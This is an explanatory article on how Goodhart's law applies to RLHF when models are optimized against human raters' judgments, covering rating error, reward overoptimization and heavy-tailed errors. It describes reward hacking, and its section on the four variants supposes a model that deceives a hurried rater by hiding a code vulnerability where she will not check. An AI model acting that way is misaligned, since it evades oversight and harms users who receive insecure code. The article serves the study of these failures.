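# Which variants of Goodhart's law describe optimization against a human rater's judgments

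## Human ratings as a stand-in for quality

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart put it forward in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. School exam results, for example, are a fair guide to what pupils know, but become a worse one when teachers teach to the exam. The law is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to produce answers that people rate highly. A high rating is evidence that an answer is good, but the training optimizes for the rating rather than for quality itself.

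### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect preferences from raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, often on a graded scale that the developers later reduce to a win and a loss. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is a second language model that outputs a single number for each answer. In the last step, the original model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs.

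Most reward models rest on a simple assumption about choice, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer *i* has a hidden score *r*ᵢ, and the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance and one that leads by three points has a 95 percent chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Lambert points out that the winner of a comparison may not be good, since both answers may be wrong and the chosen one merely less bad.

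RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Developers also train models on example answers and, in mathematics and programming, on rewards from a program that checks the result. AI systems supply some of the preference data that once came only from people, but the leading companies do not publish how much. According to Lambert, human preferences mainly affect style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, which a program also cannot check.

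### Two gaps

Quality can go missing at two places in this pipeline. The reward model may mispredict the rater, and the rater may misjudge the answer. Let R be the reward model's score, U the rater's approval, and V the true quality of the output by the standard the rater is meant to apply. Then

R − V = (R − U) + (U − V).

The best-known experiment on the subject measures the first bracket. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained other models, most of them far smaller, to imitate this "gold" model's choices on 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized against the imitations and tracked the gold score, which rose for a while and then fell. This design saves the cost of human labels, but it also sets U equal to V by definition, since whatever the gold model scores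 highly counts as good. In their limitations section, the researchers say that the mismatch between labels and actual human intent is a further source of overoptimization (the range in which the proxy keeps rising while true quality falls), and that their set-up does not capture it. One of their examples is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to *appear* to grasp a ball.

Which Goodhart variants apply to a human rater is a question about this uncaptured part, U − V. Remedies for the other gap, between R and U, do little to reduce it. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons and larger reward models both improved gold scores, and a developer can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model. These steps bring R closer to U, but even a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and the policy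 would be trained on them.

In a deployed system, a fall in quality looks much the same whether the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgments or those judgments mismeasure quality. One way to tell is to ask the raters to judge the bad answers. The reward model is at fault if they disapprove, and the ratings are at fault if they approve.

### What rating error consists of

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as

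U = V + X,

where V is true utility and X is error. Their U is the reward model's score. The same equation describes a human rater if U stands for approval, and X is then the rating error: the amount by which approval exceeds or falls short of true quality.

Some of that error is random, as when a rater skips a line, is tired or clicks the wrong button. If these errors are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the average of *m* ratings has an error variance of s²/*m*, which becomes negligible with enough ratings. The rest is systematic bias, which raters share. If nearly everyone finds confident prose more convincing than it deserves, averaging a thousand ratings does not reduce that bias.

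*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction for the effects of stress and strain on raters. If these effects are independent and centre on a stable judgment, more labels average them out. If working conditions push many raters in one direction for a long time, the shift remains after aggregation, even if each rater's state is independent of the others'. Correlation between raters adds to the problem by reducing the number of effectively independent ratings. The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan and has no data yet showing that stress has shifted any real dataset, but the statistical point applies to shared error from any source.

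Because comparisons reveal only differences, what the reward model learns from is

U₁ − U₂ = (V₁ − V₂) + (X₁ − X₂).

A rater who is equally generous to every answer therefore does no harm. Harmful bias favours some answers over others, and to do so consistently it must depend on something the rater can see, called a cue. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length (longer answers look more helpful) and confidence (raters prefer a fluent wrong answer) among the common sources of error in preference data. Lambert adds formatting, the opening words of an answer, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a person's stated or implied view even when it is wrong.

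One might object that V does not exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that some tasks have no single correct preference, since one user may want detail that another considers clutter. Defining V by the standard the rater is meant to apply partly answers this objection. If the instructions leave length open, for example, a disagreement over length is not an error. But instructions can be vague, so some of the difficulty remains. V is easiest to defend for technical questions, where a proposed repair either works or fails.

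### A rater with five minutes

Suppose a programmer's script works well on small files but runs out of memory on a large one. He asks a model for help and says he suspects the database library. The model replies with a 500-word diagnosis and corrected code. A rater has five minutes to judge the reply. She can read it once and perhaps look up one claim, but she cannot run the code on a file of that size. So she judges it by its thoroughness, confident tone, clear headings, and agreement with the programmer's suspicion.

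Five minutes is within the range that working raters describe. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* gives limits of 60 seconds to several minutes for choosing between two chatbot responses, and reports complaints from raters who guessed on technical topics. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a Guardian interview with a rater of Google's models whose time limit was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Raters may also lack expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their field. These press accounts rest on a few workers and leaked guidance, so they show that such conditions occur, but not how common they are.

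In an invented example, answer A is short and a little hesitant, but correctly says that the script loads the whole file at once, and its true quality is 7. Answer B is long and confident, agrees with the programmer that the library is to blame, and includes code that does not help. Its true quality is 4. If raters judged on quality alone, A's three-point lead would win it 95 percent of comparisons. But if these features of B add four points to its approval from hurried raters, B scores 8 to A's 7, and 73 percent of raters choose B. The other 27 percent choose A because of random error, which here happens to favor the better answer. Adding ten thousand raters with the same five minutes would make the 73 percent estimate more precise, and the reward model would correctly learn that raters prefer B. Giving raters an hour and a test machine could reverse that preference.

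### How hard approval is pursued

How much damage a bias of this kind does depends on optimization strength, meaning how strongly training or selection favors answers that raters approve of. The simplest process is best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers from the starting policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. With *n* = 1 there is no optimization, and optimization gets stronger as *n* increases.

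To put different settings on one scale, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))], averaged over outputs y from π.

The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat, and identical policies are 0 nats apart. For best-of-*n* the usual formula is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

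which gives about 1.8 nats at *n* = 16 and 5.9 nats at *n* = 1,000. Gao and colleagues went as far as *n* = 60,000, or 10 nats. To read these figures, raise e to the power of the KL: at 1.8 nats an answer from the optimized policy is, in the geometric mean, about six times as likely as it was under the starting policy, and at 5.9 nats nearly 370 times. Growth is slow because each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

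Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and can be far above the true KL. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely appears twice among the *n* samples, which is a reasonable assumption for 500 words of technical advice but not for a yes-or-no question.

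The formula does not depend on the scorer. Best-of-16 moves the policy by the same 1.8 nats whether the scores track quality or word count, so KL measures how far a policy has moved but not whether it has improved.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and there the usual control is a KL penalty. The algorithm maximizes

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

and as Beirami and colleagues recall, the best policy under this objective has a closed form, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β). The weight given to reward is thus 1/β. With β = 1, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by 2.7. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a penalty of this sort. Its main purpose, in the account of Kwa and colleagues, is to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model learned, where its errors should be small.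 That reasoning concerns R − U. For U − V the penalty helps only as far as raters judge ordinary answers well, and answer B above is quite ordinary.

KL values are not comparable across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization, partly because a policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting reward. Within one method, higher KL does go with stronger optimization.

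### Four ways for approval and quality to part

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, which are usually divided into the four variants in Scott Garrabrant's essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). His examples use height as a stand-in for basketball ability. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of the four variants, splits three of them into subtypes, and notes that the variants often occur together. Each variant has a counterpart in the case of the five-minute rater.

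In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high approval also selects for favourable rating errors. Several of sixteen replies to the programmer may be about equally good, and the top-rated one probably ranks first partly because the rater missed its weak paragraph.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces outputs unlike those for which approval tracked quality. Among ordinary replies, the more detailed ones may well be better, so a rater who rewards detail judges quality fairly well. But if a model is trained on that preference for long enough, its replies run to 4,000 words, which nobody can check in five minutes and which may bury the repair.

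In causal Goodhart, optimization raises approval by changing something that does not raise quality. People who understand memory errors tend to write about them with confidence, so confidence and correctness go together in what the rater has read before. A model that learns the confident tone gains the rater's approval without becoming more accurate about memory errors.

The adversarial variant requires an agent that exploits the rater's judgments to serve a different goal. For example, a model that aims to get insecure code into use would make its reply flawless where a hurried rater is likely to check, and put the vulnerability where she will not reach. Some definitions of this variant require more of the agent than others. Gao and colleagues reserve it for a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy", and judged the models in their own experiment too weak to do so.

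## Random rating error and the regressional variant

If the top-rated of sixteen replies ranks first partly because the rater skipped a paragraph, its rating overstates its quality. The size of the overstatement depends on how much quality and rating error each vary between replies. In the simplest model, quality (V) and rating error (X) are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero.

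### The shrinkage formula

Approval is U = V + X. Because V and X are independent, the variance of approval is Var(V) + Var(X), and the covariance of quality with approval is just Var(V). The best straight-line prediction of quality from approval therefore has the slope

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With this slope, the remainder V − kU is uncorrelated with U. For normal variables of this sort, that makes it independent of U, so its average is the same at every level of approval. The line then gives the exact expected quality:

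E[V | U = u] = μ + k(u − μ),

where μ is the average quality of the policy's answers. An answer rated ten points above average is, in expectation, 10k points better than average. If quality and error vary equally, k is 1/2 and half of the apparent lead is luck. Gao and colleagues prove the same formula for a reward model's errors, and show that it also holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within narrow bounds.

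If answers differ in quality at all, k is greater than zero, so expected quality rises with approval at every level. Part of the optimization selects for lucky errors, in proportion to their share of the variance, but the rest improves quality. For this case, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends still choosing the option with the highest score but expecting less of it than the score suggests.

### Sixteen answers, one rater

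Let V and X both have variance 1, and let the average answer have quality 0. A model writes sixteen answers, a rater scores each once, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

The calculation needs the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for such values, which for the maximum is

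eₙ = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

with φ the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. At *n* = 16 it comes to about 1.77. A perfect rater, whose scores equal quality, would thus find an answer of expected quality 1.77. The real rater's scores have variance 2, so the highest of them averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Multiplying by k = 1/2 gives an expected quality of 1.25.

If each answer's score is the mean of four independent raters' scores, the error variance falls to 1/4 and k rises to 0.8. The highest mean score is about 1.97, lower than before because random error adds less to it, and the expected quality is 1.58. In general, with Var(V) = 1, the chosen answer has expected quality eₙ√k.

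| Answers drawn | Top score, one rater | Quality, one rater | Quality, mean of four raters | Quality, perfect rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.90 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and quality widens down the table, but quality never falls. One noisy rater needs a hundred answers to do as well as a perfect rater does with sixteen. Random error therefore means using about six times as many answers here and moving the policy twice as far from its starting point (3.6 nats instead of 1.8).

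Choosing among fifty answers rated once each gives a quality of 1.59, slightly higher than choosing among sixteen answers rated four times each, and takes 50 ratings instead of 64. If random error were the only problem, a developer could draw more answers. The reason to add raters instead is that it improves the choice without optimizing harder, which matters if other Goodhart variants appear at higher optimization strength.

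### If quality falls while approval rises

The model yields a test. If optimization raises approval while expected quality falls, something other than this simple regressional effect is at work. Gao and colleagues apply the test to their own experiment. Their gold scores rose and then fell as the proxy score increased, so they conclude that either the errors broke the model's assumptions or another variant was present. (Heavy-tailed error, where very large errors are not rare enough, is one way to break them.)

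"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also separates regressional from extremal Goodhart in the curve fitted to best-of-*n*. The gold score follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the paper interprets the amount by which the proxy's slope exceeds α as regressional loss. It attributes the β term, which eventually pulls the curve down, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Under some simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh labels and refitting the reward model several times during training reduces the damage from the β term but does not change the regressional loss.

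The labels in that experiment contained no random errors, because the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested random errors by training reward models on a public set of human preferences after flipping between 0 and 50 percent of the labels at random. Wu then sampled up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer each reward model scored highest, and graded the selected answers with a model trained on the unflipped labels. The gain from selection shrank as the share of flipped labels grew. At 50 percent, selection was no better than picking an answer at random, though the corrupted models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising with the number of sampled answers.

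This is what the theory predicts for comparisons. If a share ε of labels flips at random, a true preference probability P becomes

P′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2).

An answer that should win 95 percent of comparisons wins 77 percent when a fifth of the labels flip, and half when the flip rate ε is 1/2. The better answer remains the favorite at any flip rate below that. In Wu's results, however, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the labels got noisier, so a reward model trained on pure noise still ranked answers, largely by length. Random error in the labels had allowed a systematic error in the model fitted to them. This systematic error is part of the gap between reward model and rater, but it means that noisy labels can do more harm downstream than the formula implies.

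The test can rule out random error as the sole problem but cannot confirm it. Even when quality rises, other variants may be present but too weak to reverse the trend. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart, for example, to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

It also requires a measure of quality other than the ratings used to select the answer. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests a second proxy whose error is independent of the first's. In the worked example, the first rater gave the winning answer 2.50, and a new rater will give it 1.25 on average. The drop measures how much luck contributed to the choice. But if both raters are impressed by the same confident tone, their errors are not independent, and the second score will also be too high. For the programmer's script, running the repaired code on the large file would be a better check.

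### Whether this counts as Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that an effect that never makes optimization harmful is a poor example of a law about measures that fail. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if seven-foot players are still better on average than players of six foot three, height is still a good measure at the upper end. Selecting on height has not made it a worse measure. The essay argues that calling this Goodhart's law means only that people who cannot measure something perfectly will not optimize it perfectly. It suggests keeping the name for failures beyond that unavoidable loss.

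In the original taxonomy, Garrabrant calls the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. Manheim and Garrabrant go further and call it the most fundamental, because any inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail.

In the normal model, whether approval remains a good measure among the best-rated answers depends on what "a good measure" means. The slope k is the same among these answers as among all the others, so an extra point of approval predicts the same increase in quality, which supports the objection. But the correlation between approval and quality falls. With equal variances, it is 0.71 over all answers but only about 0.36 within the top-rated sixteenth, because those answers differ little in approval, while quality at any given level of approval varies as much as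 before. The essay mentions this effect of a restricted range but sets it aside as not what the taxonomy was meant to describe. In practice, the effect means that a rater's scores separate good answers from bad ones better than they separate the best from the nearly best.

Whether to call this Goodhart's law is partly a matter of taste, but the variant is worth keeping in the taxonomy because it supplies the baseline that the monotonicity test needs. We can recognize a larger loss only if we know how much loss ordinary error causes.

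### What agreement between raters measures

How well the model describes real raters depends on what their errors consist of. The usual evidence is how often they agree. *TaP* (2025) reports that human agreement approached 80 percent on a sample of 300 prompts, above a comparison range of 60 to 75 percent. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs. The researchers made the comparisons hard by removing the weaker reports beforehand. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts.

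Agreement rates alone cannot show whether averaging experts' judgments makes them more accurate. If every expert independently picks the better report with probability *p*, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 71.4 percent implies that *p* is about 0.83 or 0.17. A majority of three experts would be right 92 percent of the time in the first case, but wrong 92 percent of the time in the second, where some feature misleads them all into usually preferring the worse report.

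Pooling judgments from enough raters removes almost all random error, but it leaves whatever the raters have in common, which may be a sound judgment or a shared mistake. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare chatbot responses that placed advertisements differently, then repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated preferences in each. The reliability between halves was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they did not.

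Raters also disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets with several raters per pair of answers and found conflicting preferences in 39 percent of pairs in the first and 24 percent in the second. They then read samples of these conflicts and assigned one or more causes to each. Differing tastes in length contributed to 38 percent of the sampled conflicts in the first dataset and 44 percent in the second, and formatting contributed to 20 and 32 percent. Errors in the answers, which some raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14 and 24 percent. Assigning causes is partly a matter of interpretation, and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most dissenting raters chose an answer by accident.

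*Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies sources of disagreement, likewise separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. For rating error the distinction suggests splitting X into a bias common to all raters, the personal taste of each rater, and slips on the occasion. If these are independent of one another, the mean of *m* raters has an error variance of

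Var(shared bias) + [Var(taste) + Var(slips)] / m.

Asking one rater *m* times reduces the error from slips but not from the rater's personal taste. Taste therefore counts as random error if the developer draws many raters from a varied pool, and as bias if the same few people rate everything.

If half of the error variance in the worked example is shared, four raters raise the expected quality from 1.25 to 1.39 instead of 1.58, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 1.44. Quality still increases with approval in this version because the shared part is assumed to be normally distributed and unrelated to quality. But the calculation understates the danger of shared bias, because a policy can learn to produce a feature that all raters overrate, though it cannot learn to produce one rater's mistake on demand.

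### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking the same person twice isolates random rating errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked in the past. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Ten of the people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 73.9 percent where they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. If every choice is between two options and equally noisy, 68 percent agreement means that each choice matches the person's settled preference about 80 percent of the time.

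Ten people are a small sample, but close calls were easier to overturn than clear ones, as we would expect from random error. However, the method cannot detect shared bias, because a rater who overrates confident prose each time counts as consistent.

The wording of instructions can add either random or systematic error to ratings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten experienced annotators rated 650 items under instructions that had the same meaning but different phrasing. The study reports human agreement of 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a drop of 0.07 from rephrasing. If a developer varies the wording, these effects partly average out. If every rater gets the same instructions, as is normal practice, the wording influences all their ratings in the same way.

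Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of what looks like preference in such data is not preference. They searched two datasets with 100-point scales for cases where one person had scored near-duplicates. In PRISM, which collects ratings of chatbot answers, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for prompts with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 cases.

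Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that rater inconsistency tends towards permissive ratings, so it is not symmetric noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

The finding counts against the assumption that errors average zero, but it need not mean that raters share a permissive taste, because guessing on a bounded scale could produce some of it. Someone who picks numbers at random averages about 50, so on a prompt that deserves 90 the error averages −40. Someone who gives almost everything 95 also has little room to be inconsistent. If a share *g* of the ratings are random guesses, the average rating is (1 − g)V + 50g, which still rises with V. The prompts therefore keep their order, but their ratings shift relative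 to any fixed cutoff between harmful and harmless. That would be a serious problem for a safety filter and a smaller one for best-of-*n*, which uses only the order. The published figures are not enough to tell how much of the 13 points comes from guessing and how much from a real difference in standards.

Wu's study also includes an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI responses. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants raised no objection to 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Some praised the substituted response for qualities it did not have.

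Wu takes this as evidence that context constructs preferences in ways that averaging will not repair, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. The participants had already made their choices before the swap, and nothing in the design shows that those choices were wrong, or wrong in a common direction. The experiment does show that asking raters for reasons is a poor safeguard, since they will defend a label they never gave. Raters would thus not notice a recording fault that swapped labels at random, but Wu's other experiment found that such random flipping weakens selection without reversing it.

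Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained raters does involve a shared direction, and they calculate how far it could move the ratings. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference moves by fδ. In one of their illustrations, *f* is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, which turns an even choice into 53 to 47. The reward model would learn a reward difference of about 0.12 points. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, that difference would multiply the favored answer's odds by 3.3.

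To illustrate the effect of correlation between raters, they give the example of 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200. If the correlation within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent raters. All of these inputs are assumptions, and no one has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The most direct test would be to check whether raters' liking for unconditionally validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material, but this requires records of individual raters that outside researchers do not have.

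## When random error alone can cancel the gain

The result that expected quality keeps rising with approval assumes that random errors follow a normal distribution, which almost never produces very large values. If a rater's errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, the top-rated answers may be mostly those with an enormous error, and selecting them may not improve quality at all.

### Light and heavy tails

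The tail of an error distribution describes how fast the probability of an error larger than x shrinks as x grows. In a light tail it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve. In a heavy tail it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The formal condition in Kwa and colleagues is that X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

A normally distributed error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million ratings. An error that follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, exceeds five standard deviations about once in 620 ratings, and exceeding ten is only about eight times rarer.

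The tail also determines what usually produces a very high rating. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is large, the most likely cause is one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. Suppose that quality and error each have variance 1 and that an answer's approval is ten points above average. If both are normal, five points of quality plus five of error is about 70 billion times as likely as average quality plus ten points of error. If the error instead follows the heavy-tailed distribution above, average quality plus ten points of error is about 18,000 times as likely as the even split.

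### Unlimited approval at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the KL penalty. For any heavy-tailed distribution, any target M and any budget ε, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the first is below ε. The proof raises the total probability of values above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, since each of these values is larger than t. The KL cost is roughly

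(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)),

and for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, let P(X > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. A policy that gives errors above 1,000 a total probability of 1 percent gains about 15 points of average approval with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives errors above one million a total probability of one in 100,000 gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, P(X > t) = e^(−t), policies with these thresholds and probabilities would each gain about 10 points with a divergence of about 10 nats.

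The result carries over to language models because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over answers, there is a policy that produces it. If quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy must have almost the same average quality. Approval can therefore grow without limit while average quality barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

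The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow, which could leave room for real improvement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect ordinary training to miss rare errors. It proves, for a simplified policy and rewards between −1 and 1, that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable answers barely change the course of training, because an answer affects the policy in proportion to its probability. But the probability threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, and it also shrinks as the errors get larger, so the result offers little protection against the huge errors in a heavy tail.

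A second theorem avoids the question of what training finds by modelling optimization as selection. If error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Accepting only answers with extremely high approval therefore yields average quality. If quality has the heavier tail instead, approval remains an excellent guide to quality among the answers with the highest approval, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show for power-law distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

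### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for light-tailed error that is independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

Quality usually has an upper limit. A repaired script, for example, can at best work perfectly. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what best-of-*n* does in that case. The first three rows of the table assume that error is independent of quality.

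| Rating error | Expected quality as *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Student's t or power law | Eventually returns to the starting average |
| Normal, with most variance on the worst answers | Falls below the starting average |

Quality can return to average very slowly. In simulations, Student's t error with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a clear decline in quality by *n* = 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at that point, although the theory guarantees that it eventually falls.

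### Two reward models with light tails

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on the chat model's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

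They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was extremely improbable and scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.02 points and add 13 nats of KL divergence, which is far less reward per nat than the theorem's policies achieve.

These measurements are of R, the reward model's score, and provide little evidence about human raters. A rater who misses a flaw adds one wrong comparison to the training data, however disastrous the flaw, so the reward model may never learn how large the error was. Conversely, a reward model can produce extreme scores that no person could give, because Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit.

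Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to search for token patterns that a reward model overrates, the rewards it received developed a heavier upper tail. This search can produce nonsensical text, which a human rater would reject, so the heavier tail lies mainly in the difference between the reward model's scores and the rater's.

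In another experiment they created heavy tails by raising each reward to a power as high as ten while keeping its sign. This doesn't change any rankings, but training with a KL penalty then raised the proxy reward and lowered the score from a stronger evaluator. The same transformation would not affect best-of-*n*, which uses only ranks. Whether a tail is heavy therefore depends partly on the scale a developer chooses for the reward.

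### Ratings on a fixed scale

Human ratings usually have a fixed scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval cannot exceed 7, and no bounded variable is heavy-tailed in the formal sense. So the theorem about unlimited approval cannot literally apply to scores on such a scale.

However, a fixed scale limits approval but not necessarily the error. Since X = U − V, the error is bounded only if quality is also bounded below. A reply that wipes the user's disk may be far worse than a score of 1 would indicate, and a rater who gives it a 7 makes a very large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a general version of this argument, which they call speculative, that when the measure has no long upper tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal.

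Even with bounded quality, occasional complete mistakes put a ceiling on what selection can achieve. Let a share *p* of answers be correct, and let raters give the top mark to a share *a* of correct answers and *b* of wrong ones. Once *n* is large enough that some answer always gets the top mark, the chance that the selected answer is correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

and drawing more answers does not change it. With *a* = 80 percent and *b* = 5 percent, the ceiling is 94 percent if half the answers are correct, but only 14 percent if one in a hundred is.

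Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling with unit tests (short programs that check code) in place of a rater. When they also penalized wrong code that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong solution exceeded the benefit of a correct one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked accepted answers, and the more attempts a problem had needed before an answer passed, the more likely that answer was to be wrong.

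In this pass/fail model, selection still does no worse than picking at random, provided raters give correct answers the top mark at least as often as wrong ones. Very bad answers can make selection do worse than random. Suppose ordinary answers have an average quality of 5, and the 1 percent of them that earn the top mark average 9. One answer in a thousand contains a command that deletes the user's files, and its quality is −100. If raters miss half of these commands and give those answers the top mark, they make up about 5 percent of all top-marked answers. The average quality of a top-marked answer is then 3.8, compared with 4.9 for an answer picked at random. If raters missed only one command in ten, the top-marked average would be 7.9.

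### Errors that depend on quality

In the last example, raters make their largest errors on the worst replies, which violates the assumption that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption "seems to be violated in practice". They suggest that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed. They add that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may instead have had heavier tails.

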